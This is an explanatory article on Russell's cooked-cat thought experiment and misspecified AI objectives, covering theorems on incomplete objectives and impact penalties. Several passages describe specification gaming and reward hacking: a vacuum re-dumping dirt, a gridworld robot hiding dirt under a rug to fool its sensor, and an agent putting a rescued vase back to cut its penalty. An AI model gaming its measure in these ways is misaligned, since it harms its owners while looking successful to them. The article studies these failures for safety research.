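# Household robots that sacrifice one family value for another: the cooked cat and misspecified goals

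## The robot, the empty fridge and the cat

The cooked cat is a thought experiment in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has told it in interviews, lectures and print since 2015. In it, a household robot does the job its owners gave it in a way that destroys something they love but never thought to mention.

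In *Human Compatible*, a book on how people can keep control of intelligent machines, Russell (2019) imagines a future domestic robot looking after the children while a parent works late. The children are hungry and the refrigerator is empty, so the robot roasts the family's cat, taking into account its nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Within a few hours the news spreads worldwide, and the entire domestic-robot industry is out of business.

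The passage appears under the heading "Reasons for Optimism", which may surprise readers who know the story as a warning. Russell usually tells it as a kind of good news. He argues that no manufacturer could survive such an incident, so manufacturers will work hard to teach machines what people care about, and will do so long before anyone builds a machine more intelligent than its makers.

### How the story changed

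The cat began as an aside in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an April 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine. Asked about differences in human values, Russell replied that a domestic robot would have to share a good cross-section of those values, or it would do stupid things like putting the cat in the oven because there was no food in the fridge. He said real life is full of such trade-offs, and nobody would want a robot in the house whose choices showed that it was "missing some chunk of what's obvious to humans".

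In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a June 2016 article in Scientific American, Russell wrote that the robot does not realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Later versions kept this comparison and added a mock newspaper headline, "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner". The headline appears in the conference slides of Russell (2017), from January, and in his April TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He was still showing it when he lectured at Northeastern University in Boston, according to Castañón's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* (October 15, 2018).

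The robot's fault differs slightly between tellings. In the 2015 version, the robot lacks one part of human values. In the 2016 and 2017 versions, it weighs the cat's value as food against its value as a pet and gets the comparison wrong. The 2019 version returns to a missing value. A robot that gives the pet no weight and one that gives it too little will both cook the cat, but they need different repairs. Someone has to notice that the value is missing in the first robot and correct its weight in the second.

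The tellings also differ in what the robot is asked to do, though the request is always ordinary and never mentions the cat. The robot in *Human Compatible* has the broad job of looking after the children, while the one in the TED talk has to feed them. Conn (2016) leaves out the children in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The owner, who has forgotten to buy meat, asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner and comes home to find that the robot has cooked the cat. In John Thornhill's column for the Financial Times, which the NZ Herald reprinted, a parent who is running late asks for a meal and gets "a feline fricassee".

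The story comes with three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others. One is that the robot lacks some human values, and that this is enough to turn a sensible errand into a disaster.

Russell told Quanta Magazine that after one or two such incidents, people would lose confidence and stop buying from the robots' makers. In his TED talk, he said a single incident would end the industry. He gives the result he expects in the title of a short piece for TIME, *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*.

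The design claim is that a well-made robot would check first. In Northeastern University's account of the lecture, the robot sees the empty fridge and the nearby cat, and calls mom to ask whether it may cook the cat.

These claims don't depend on each other. Cats might be at risk even if the first accident didn't put buyers off, and buyers might ruin a careless manufacturer without anyone having found that a telephone call would solve the problem.

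### Objectives and the standard model

An objective, in the technical sense, is the quantity that a machine's makers or users have set it to maximize. Engineers also call it a reward function or a utility function. In its simplest form, it is a rule that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number as its score.

To optimise an objective is to look for the action with the highest score. The machine considers the actions open to it, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predictions and takes the best. Since predictions are uncertain, it normally works with an expected score, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

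expected score of a plan = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × score of the outcome)

In an invented example, the robot's objective is how well fed the children are at bedtime, on a scale from 0 to 10. A few crackers from the cupboard will certainly score 2. An order from a shop that may already have closed has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0, so its expected score is 5. Roasting the cat has a 90 percent chance of scoring 10 and a 10 percent chance of burning the meal and scoring 0, so its expected score is 9, and the robot chooses it. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the cat's life because the scale measures only how well fed the children are. Better forecasts of the shop's closing time or the oven's reliability would not change that.

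In an essay for Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, Russell writes that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine can maximise a function very well and still choose something that any ordinary person would find idiotic, if that function poorly matches what people value. Russell questions his field's usual defence, that the decisions were great and only the utility function was wrong, which is not the AI system's fault. We would blame a person who behaved that way, he argues, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

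Russell calls the practice behind that defence the standard model of AI. People build an optimising machine, give it a fixed objective, and let it run. The machine acts as if the objective fully described what people want. He finds the same approach in other fields. Control engineers design systems that minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design policies to maximise utility, welfare or profit. In all these fields, somebody else decides what the function should be.

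Russell argues that the standard model worked tolerably while machines were stupid and could do little. If the objective was wrong, someone could probably switch the machine off, fix the problem and try again. The model becomes dangerous as machines get more capable and act more widely. His deeper complaint is that nobody can write the objective down properly. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarises his argument that a designer would have to include every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat, give each the correct weight, and know what the right ones are.

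The cat story does not fit this model perfectly. In the TED talk, Russell says that the robot "hasn't quite learned the human value function properly", which describes a machine that has only partly learned its values from people, rather than one given a bad objective by a programmer. The dinner still goes wrong because the robot acts as though what it has learned so far were complete. The source of the objective seems to matter less here than whether the machine treats it as settled.

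### Midas, Wiener and the three principles

Russell calls the general difficulty the King Midas problem. In Greek legend, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly that, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too.

The modern source is Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was partly a response to a program that had learned to play checkers better than the man who wrote it. Wiener warned that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

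Russell often quotes the sentence but usually leaves out Wiener's condition, which is that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it finishes. The condition holds in the story, because the parent is at the office, does not know what is happening in the kitchen, and cannot undo it afterwards.

Wiener's paper also retells a story closer to the cat example than Midas is, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon an official from the factory where the man's son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The man's wish was modest and was granted exactly, but it killed a member of his household.

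In place of the standard model Russell proposes three principles, which he addresses to the people who design machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The 2016 version used "values" where the book uses "preferences". Russell changed the word because readers thought he was proposing a moral code for robots, when he meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like, including small things like which pizza they want.

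Under these principles, the robot treats a request for dinner as incomplete evidence of what the parent wants, not as its objective. Russell told Conn that such a robot should have asked Midas whether he was sure, and whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too. It might then have suggested that he point at things one at a time and say a magic word to turn them to gold. The robot that calls the parent is likewise checking what a person wants before it acts.

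### Why a kitchen

Most of Russell's other examples are on a much larger scale. In one, a superintelligent system looking for a cure for cancer induces tumours in every living person, since that is the quickest way to run the trials. In another, a machine that has to reverse the acidification of the oceans uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A reader who doubts that such machines will ever exist can dismiss both examples, but the cat example requires only a robot that can cook and recognise meat. Russell wrote in his January 2017 slides that we need machines to share our values "even for subintelligent systems in human environments".

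The stakes are also familiar, so readers can judge the robot's decision without a theory of ethics, technical knowledge or an expert's opinion. And the request is innocent. A parent who wants the children fed has done nothing to deserve the result, whereas the story of Midas can be read as a fable about a greedy man who deserved his. The usual advice to be careful what you wish for is not much help when the request is this ordinary.

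The story also involves no malice, from the robot or anyone else. In Scientific American, Russell called the Hollywood plot in which machines spontaneously turn evil "just silly" and said the real worry is a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what we want. A newspaper might well use the headline's word "deranged", but nothing in the story's robot has broken down.

However, the example's small scale limits what it shows. A family can switch off a household robot that makes this mistake and send it back, and Russell thinks the standard model was tolerable when people could do that. The cat shows how an objective can go wrong, but it does not by itself show that the same mistake would be catastrophic in a more powerful machine. Russell makes that case with other arguments.

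### Illustration and prediction

People use the story to illustrate the claim that if a capable machine pursues a fixed objective that leaves something out, it may sacrifice the thing left out. This claim is conditional, so it could be true even if no robot ever harmed a cat, and one can test it with arithmetic or in a simulation. People also use the story to predict that some robot will do this, or something like it, and that buyers will then abandon the product. The relevant evidence for that prediction is how actual robots choose their actions, what has gone wrong in actual homes, and how customers reacted.

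Russell generally opens with "imagine", which suggests an illustration, but his claim about the industry is a forecast, made with little hedging. Conn comes nearest to putting a date on the accident itself, writing that "by the late 2020s" people may be able to ask a robot for that high-protein dinner and may then find the cat gone. The illustration and the forecast are best judged separately, because the logic can be sound even if the accident is unlikely.

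Either way, the story leaves several questions open. When does an objective count as wrong, given that every objective leaves something out? Is the cat's death a side effect of the plan, like knocking over a vase on the way to the stove, or is it the plan itself? How could a robot respect a limit that nobody has stated, and how should it weigh a pet against a hungry child when the family cares about both? Would a robot that was unsure of its objective call the parent, and how often could it call before the parent stopped answering? Critics doubt that a robot able to cook dinner could know so little about cats, but would a robot that knew better still cook one? And what have the machines already in people's homes done to animals, and did anyone stop buying them as a result?

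## What makes a goal misspecified

A goal is misspecified when it differs from what the people who set it want, so that a robot can score well on it and leave them worse off. Every objective leaves something out, so an omission alone does not make an objective misspecified. For example, a robot that ignores the colour of the plates does no harm in a family that doesn't care about their colour.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification precisely by comparing two scores. The true score ranks outcomes as the people concerned would rank them, though nobody can write it down in full. The proxy is the score the machine uses. The objective is misspecified whenever the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true score. Doubling every proxy score or adding ten to each doesn't affect whether the objective is misspecified, because the machine would still make the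 same choices.

A proxy fails this strict test if it ranks two bad dinners at the bottom of the list in the wrong order, even though a robot that always serves the top dinner would never act on the mistake. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on a system in training. In the best-known harmful kind, a bad output scores higher than the best one, as the cat dinner does.

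### Five dinners

Suppose the robot is programmed to score a dinner as its nutrition minus its cost. The family cares about both, but would also subtract points for the loss of a pet, say 1,000 for the cat and 800 for a child's rabbit.

| Plan | Nutrition | Cost | Robot's score | Loss the robot ignores | Family's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook the cat | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1,000 | −992 |
| Cook the child's rabbit | 8 | 1 | 7 | 800 | −793 |
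| Cook a hen kept for eating | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Order a delivery | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Serve crackers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot cooks the cat, but the family would have chosen the hen. The two scores agree exactly on three of the five plans (the hen, the delivery and the crackers), so an engineer who tested the robot only on those three would find nothing wrong with it.

If someone forbids cooking the cat, the robot takes the best remaining plan, which is to cook the rabbit, and the family ends up at −793 instead of −992. If someone forbids cooking the rabbit as well, the robot cooks the hen. Two bans are enough here because the table has only five rows and anyone can read them all. A real house has no such table. The goldfish and a classmate's guinea pig staying for the weekend also contain protein, and the family may discover which ban it needed only when it comes home.

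A broader ban, such as "Never cook an animal that lives here", protects the cat and the rabbit but also rules out the hen, so the family gets a delivery worth 4 instead of a roast worth 6. "Never cook a pet" works only if the robot can tell that the rabbit is a pet and the hen is not, and nothing in the programmed score would help it do so.

AI developers have the same experience on a larger scale. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, compare it to whack-a-mole, where developers patch one misbehaviour and another appears where they weren't looking. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but argue that there are too many to list in advance.

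The dinners also show how a more capable robot can serve its owners worse. A robot that can only open packets serves crackers. One that can also use a telephone orders a delivery, and one that can roast a hen does that. These first two new skills raise the family's score from 2 to 4 to 6. When the robot learns to catch and cook a rabbit, the family's score drops to −793, and when it learns to do the same with a cat, the score drops to −992. The robot's own score keeps rising, from 2 to 4, 6, 7 and then 8, so anyone who watched only that score would see steady progress.

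The penalties don't have to be exactly 1,000 to prevent this, since any penalty above 2 for the cat and above 1 for the rabbit puts the hen on top. But penalties that are large enough on one night may be too small on another. Suppose a programmer sets both at 3. The cat now scores 5 and the rabbit 4, so the hen wins with 6. On a night when there is no hen, the cat's 5 beats the delivery's 4, and the robot cooks the cat, possibly after years of acceptable dinners. This is a good reason to define misspecification by the whole ordering of options rather than by which one ranks first on a given evening.

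### Why omitted values go to extremes

Russell made the general argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a few months before he first told the cat story. He writes that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

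A variable the robot ignores tends to end up at an extreme, rather than staying where it was, because it is usually tied to something the objective does count. The cat is made of protein, so under the programmed score a living cat is an unused ingredient. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a machine that maximises the number of smiling faces by making each face as small as possible, which leaves room for more of them. The highest-scoring solution tends to lie at the edge of what is possible, so these results occur more reliably than they would from unlucky readings of an ambiguous instruction.

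The word "often" in Russell's claim matters because, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out, the claim is not obviously true when the variables in the objective need only reach ordinary values. The dinner examples partly support this. If the family asks for the cheapest dinner with a nutrition of at least 2, the robot serves crackers. If they ask for at least 7, the cat and the rabbit tie for cheapest. A limited target protects the pets only when a harmless plan is also the cheapest way to reach it.

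### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into a theorem. A person wants a robot to improve the world but can describe only some of what matters. The model rests on these assumptions:

- The world consists of L attributes, each measured by a number. The person prefers more of every attribute, and each has a lowest possible value, or floor.
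- The attributes compete for resources. A cost function rises with every attribute, and only states whose cost stays within a fixed limit are possible.
- The robot's objective rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest.
- The robot moves the world through possible states until its score is as high as it can get, or keeps rising without end if there is no maximum. Nobody stops it or changes its objective on the way.

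If the world settles in a final state, every attribute that the robot's objective ignores is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that its objective counts. This would raise the robot's score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

That need not be bad for the person, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem adds a condition under which the gains cannot. For any level of utility (how good the world is for the person), the states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows must form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain loosely that a big enough change in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable.

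Under this condition, a robot with any incomplete objective of the kind described will eventually bring the person's utility down to a given level u or below, however low u is, if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the state that the robot scores highest among all possible states with utility of at least u. From there, the robot can raise its score by taking a little more from the ignored attribute and adding to one that it counts. A robot that keeps going until it reaches its maximum must therefore end in a state with utility below u.

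The converse also holds. Without compactness, someone can construct an incomplete objective, and a route to its maximum, along which the person's utility keeps returning to some fixed level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness, given some technical assumptions. Here, diminishing returns means that each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses, and that this extra benefit shrinks towards zero.

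*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a small example of a misspecified goal. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and their utility is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The world starts with 3 of each, for a utility of 6. A machine that maximises happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 but reduces beauty to 0, so utility falls to about 4.25.

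### What happens without each assumption

The harm depends largely on how far beauty can fall. Neth starts the same machine from 2 of each, where utility is 4. It again ends at 4.25, but this time people are slightly better off than before, because beauty had only 2 units to lose. The theorem therefore shows that incomplete objectives do harm when something outside the objective can get bad enough, not that they always do. The kitchen meets this condition, because the worst that can happen to the cat lowers the family's utility by 1,000, while no dinner in the table scores more than 9 for nutrition.

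An omitted value can go to an extreme without making people worse off. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the machine maximises y. It drives x to its minimum, which is exactly what people would want, since a unit of y uses up as much of the limit as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong a condition. It excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective can harm people in those cases too. If the utility in the happiness example follows an S-shaped curve with upper and lower limits, compactness fails, but the machine still gives up all the beauty. I would not want to base a case against incomplete objectives on compactness alone.

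Without competition for resources, the robot has no reason to touch what its objective leaves out. If the fridge contains a leftover stew with a nutrition of 9 and no cost, the robot serves it for a score of 9. The cat survives, though the objective is still as incomplete. This is why the empty refrigerator is important in Russell's story.

The theorem also concerns a robot that never stops optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content recommendation service whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two into the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, so stopping the optimisation early would have given a better result.

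Someone might also correct the robot as it works. If the robot can waste resources, the only plan with a guarantee against loss is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score. Correction works better if the robot never gives up more than its gains require. The person can then give it a list of the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one requires, and revise the list at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement as long as the robot changes the world only slightly between revisions. Killing the cat is a large change, and a parent who checks in every hour may be too late to prevent it.

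If the robot could keep every ignored attribute unchanged, any gain in its score would be a real gain for the person. Impact penalties, which subtract points for changing the world, are based on this idea. This is difficult because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit, the attributes to protect are presumably many and unknown.

### Objectives that mention everything

A goal can include everything people value and still be misspecified. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this for objectives that rise with all the same attributes as the human objective but trade them off at different rates. If a terrible state lies on the frontier, meaning that improving any attribute there would reduce another, then some objective of this kind leads to a terrible result. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes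 both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The cat dinner lies on such a frontier. It is the only plan in the table with a nutrition of 9, so it will score highest under some set of positive weights on nutrition, cost and pets. It did so with the penalty of 3 on the night without a hen.

Cross and colleagues also consider a world with a finite number of outcomes, none of which people regard as perfect. In that world, a single wrong value can be enough to produce the worst possible outcome. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings. The machine's values match human values for three of them, but it rates the fourth, which makes two trains crash, highest. Similarly, a robot whose values matched the family's column of the dinner table except for one typing error, 10 instead of −992, would cook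 the cat. These proofs show that some bad objectives would pass a demanding test. Cross and colleagues make clear that the proofs don't estimate how often training would produce such an objective.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a fixed objective must contain before a very capable machine can pursue it safely. They consider objectives that score outcomes without regard to the actions behind them. Their lower bound on the information needed, measured in bits, comes to roughly this:

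bits needed ≥ safety threshold × bits that identify one safe outcome ÷ chance that a given outcome is achievable

The bound divides by the probability that a given outcome is achievable because the machine cannot count on any particular outcome. The hen may be gone and the shop closed, so the objective must also rank the fallbacks correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, 10 bits to identify a safe outcome and a one in a thousand chance that a given outcome is achievable, the bound is about 5,000 bits. In the paper's example of an AI system that maintains a company's software, the bound is millions or billions of terabytes.

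The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. That seems too pessimistic for a household, since a robot that learns how much the family loves the cat surely also learns something about how much they love the rabbit. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement can remain enormous, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar outcomes tend to be too.

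They also prove a result that resembles what happened when the robot learned new skills. Under their conditions, a machine that acts at random is safe, because serious damage takes competence. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over. A machine with limited abilities can be useful even with a poor objective. They call this Goldilocks' law, and the robot that can roast a hen but cannot catch a cat is a fair example of it.

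Wang and Huang reach a milder conclusion. In their model, a machine divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and its evaluators measure only some of them. The machine responds partly to the measurements and partly to what people want. It still tends to put too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, and the problem grows as it gets more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluators measure shrinks towards zero.

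The disaster in the table happens only if the robot's objective leaves out the cat almost entirely. A robot that gave the cat just 1 percent of the weight the family does would subtract 10 points for losing the cat and score the cat dinner at −2. Even at 0.2 percent, the cat dinner would only tie with the hen. A robot that valued the family's pets half as much as the family does would therefore still not cook the cat.

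### Other ways to lose the cat

A robot whose objective matches the family's exactly, with the full 1,000 points for the cat, could still cook the cat if it mistook the animal for a hare. A dead cat therefore doesn't prove that the goal was misspecified. A better camera would help with this mistake, but not with the one in the table, where the robot correctly identifies the cat and cooks it anyway.

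Whether a goal is misspecified depends on whose goal it is. If a lodger with a grudge orders the robot to roast the cat and the robot obeys, the order was not misspecified, because the robot did what the lodger wanted. The family can still complain that "obey whoever is speaking" was a bad objective to install.

A robot can also learn something other than what its makers trained it for. Suppose they correctly penalised the loss of a pet throughout training, but every pet in the training kitchens wore a collar. The robot may have learned to spare only animals with collars, and the family's cat has slipped out of hers. The makers' objective would have scored this dinner at −992, so the objective was right and the robot learned the wrong lesson from it. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains that researchers discuss this mismatch under the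 term "inner alignment" and misspecified objectives under "outer alignment".

Gaming the measure is closer to misspecification, and the two overlap. In their textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects. It can raise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again, which leaves the floor no cleaner. The objective is misspecified because it rewards collecting dirt, while the owners want a clean floor. The machine games the objective when it exploits that difference. The robot that cooks the cat is not gaming its objective, because the children do get a nutritious meal and the harm is to something else the family values.

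*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that learned a similar trick. The robot moved around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that could not detect dirt under rugs. After 500 training runs, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had put no dirt in the bin.

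Osei then subtracted points for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end, and added training demonstrations of cleaning without these tricks. The robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four loads. The penalties worked because Osei knew both ways of cheating in advance. Like the ban on cooking the cat, they rule out only particular cases, but this world was small enough to list every case.

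### Borderline cases

Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that the animal in front of it is a hare and cooks it, and it turns out to be the cat. The robot misidentified the animal, but its goal was also misspecified, because a robot with the family's values would not have taken the risk. If the meat is equally nutritious either way, cooking the animal scores 8 for the meal minus 5 percent of the 1,000-point penalty for losing the cat, an expected score of −42. Cooking the hen scores a certain 6, so the robot should cook the other animal only if the chance that it is the cat is below one in 500. If the robot cooked it at 95 percent certainty, its penalty for losing the cat must have been below 40.

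A manufacturer might train a scoring program on thousands of parents' comparisons of dinners, none of which involve pets. If the robot then searches for the dinner that the program scores highest, the program is its objective. If the program gives the cat a high score, that objective is misspecified, even though nobody set the score by hand. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats estimation error, which comes from learning from limited data, as a separate source of the gap between what developers intend and what they get. Collecting more comparisons would reduce estimation error but would not necessarily fix the objective.

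*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one small example, that a reward learned from comparisons can lead a machine to a negative average score on the true reward when a positive one was possible. The learned reward mixes up what is good in itself with what is good because of what it leads to. Parents like to see a full fridge because it means future dinners, but a robot that learned to value the full fridge for its own sake might stop the family from eating the food.

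Finally, suppose the robot has the family's true scores on Monday, when the family regards the hen as food. By Friday the youngest child has named the hen and treats it as a pet. The makers did nothing wrong, but the robot's unchanged objective no longer ranks dinners as the family would. The objective is now misspecified by the definition, and stays so until someone tells the robot about the hen or the robot finds out for itself.

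## Side effects, and harm used as a means

In technical work on misspecified goals, the usual example of a side effect is a broken vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot earns points only for moving the box, and a vase of water stands on the quickest route, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but like a rule against cooking the cat, this would cover only one kind of harm. The robot could still short an electrical socket or damage the walls.

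The robot that cooks the cat has the same fault in its objective, but the damage comes about differently. Compare three bad evenings:

- On its way to the stove, the robot knocks a vase off the hall table.
- The robot goes out to meet a delivery driver and leaves the front door open, and the cat runs away.
- The robot cooks the cat.

One way to tell a side effect from harm used as a means is to ask whether the plan would still have worked without the damage. The broken vase and the runaway cat are side effects, because the robot would have reached the stove if the vase had not broken, and the delivery would have arrived if the cat had stayed on the sofa. The death of the cooked cat is harm used as a means, because without it there would have been no meat for dinner.

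*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* uses "side effect" more broadly, to mean any real-world change that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The cat's death is a side effect under this definition too, because the goal did not prescribe it. The broader definition is useful for finding damage of every kind, but the narrower one helps more in deciding how to prevent it.

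The robot must kill the cat to carry out its plan, but not to achieve its goal, since a delivery would also feed the children. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, draw a similar contrast between a vase in the robot's path and the eggs in an omelette. The robot can walk round the vase and lose only a little time, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so they want it to spare the vase and break the eggs. A plan can therefore be acceptable even if it destroys something as a means to its goal. Whether the destruction is necessary also depends on how someone words the task, since the robot must break eggs to "make an omelette" but not to "feed the children".

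Under the doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The good must be important enough to justify the harm, so the doctrine would not excuse a robot that foresaw the cat's escape and left the door open to save a few seconds.

### What changes for the designer

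A designer can usually prevent a side effect by adjusting the plan. The robot can walk round the vase or shut the door and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. Better sensors and steadier hands also help. But cooking the cat kills it however carefully the robot works, so the robot has to drop the plan and feed the children some other way.

Harm used as a means can also be easier to spot beforehand than a side effect. A robot can break a vase that its plan doesn't include, because its model of the house may cover the distance to the stove but not the hall table. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that the system's model leaves out. But if a robot deliberately cooks the cat, its plan must include a step that turns the cat into meat, because without that step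 the robot couldn't predict that the plan would produce dinner. A person or program that checks the plan in advance could find that step, but might find nothing about the vase.

### How an impact penalty works

Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising changes to the environment in general instead of listing possible accidents one by one. They give two reasons to expect this to work. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Side effects are also similar across different jobs, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

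In the version that Krakovna and colleagues use, the robot's score at each step is:

total score = task score − β × change from the baseline

The task score is the robot's score without the penalty. The change measures how far the world is from the baseline, and β (beta) sets how much task score the robot must gain to make one unit of change worthwhile. The designer therefore has to choose a baseline, a way to measure change and a value for β.

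The penalty applies to all damage, whether or not the plan needs it, but preventing damage the plan needs can take a much higher β. Suppose that breaking the vase or losing an animal counts as one unit of change, and that the robot loses 1 point by walking round the vase and half a point by going back to shut the door. With β at 2, the robot walks round the vase and shuts the door. It still cooks the cat, because the cat dinner scores 8 − 2 = 6 and no other dinner scores more than 5. To prevent a side effect, β only has to exceed the points lost by a small detour, but to prevent harm as a means, it has to exceed everything the robot gains by choosing that plan over a harmless one. An engineer who tested this robot only with vases and doors would wrongly conclude that β was high enough.

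### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the house as the robot found it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot with this baseline would resist all change, including changes caused by natural processes and people. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which a robot moves between squares on a grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the robot earns 50 points for reaching a certain square. It can reach that square in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi.

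Scores ran from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the best possible. A robot with no penalty scored 0.8. A robot penalised for changes from the starting state, using either of the two more refined measures of change, scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. A home robot with the same penalty would have a reason to keep the children away from the crackers.

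The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot no longer has a reason to interfere. But this baseline creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their second gridworld, a vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will break, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the penalty treats an intact vase as a change. The robot can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. It did so under five of the eight penalties they tried with this baseline, although a robot with no penalty scored 0.98. Similarly, a home robot that earned points for taking the cat out of the road might have a reason to put it back.

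*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, the robot compares acting with doing nothing for that step. It receives a penalty for a change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline did well on both the sushi and vase tasks.

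When the robot leaves the front door open, the only immediate change is the door's position. By the time the cat runs off, the door is already open in both of the situations that the robot compares, so the robot is never penalized for losing the cat. To fix this, the robot can predict what would happen if it did nothing more after leaving the door open, and what would happen if it did nothing more with the door still shut. The cat escapes only if the door is open, so the robot is penalized for that difference when it leaves the door open.

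Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving a car along a winding road. If the robot does nothing, the car crashes, so a robot judged against that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. A robot with a pan of hot oil on the stove is in a similar position. A known safe routine, such as following the road or turning off the gas, might be a better baseline, but it is hard to define one that suits every task.

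### Measuring the change

The simplest measure depends on whether the robot can return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of one state from another as a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the robot is already there, falls with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the robot can't get there. A variant ignores the number of steps and counts only whether the robot can get there. The penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline.

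Under this measure, any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty of 1. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one, so after the first the robot has no reason to spare the rest. The same weakness appeared in a gridworld where a box blocks the robot's way. The robot can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it remains movable. Neither push can be exactly undone, so both receive the maximum penalty. The robot took the shorter route and scored 0 with all three baselines.

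Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many possibilities an action closes off:

change = average, over all states, of the loss in reachability compared with the baseline (gains count as zero)

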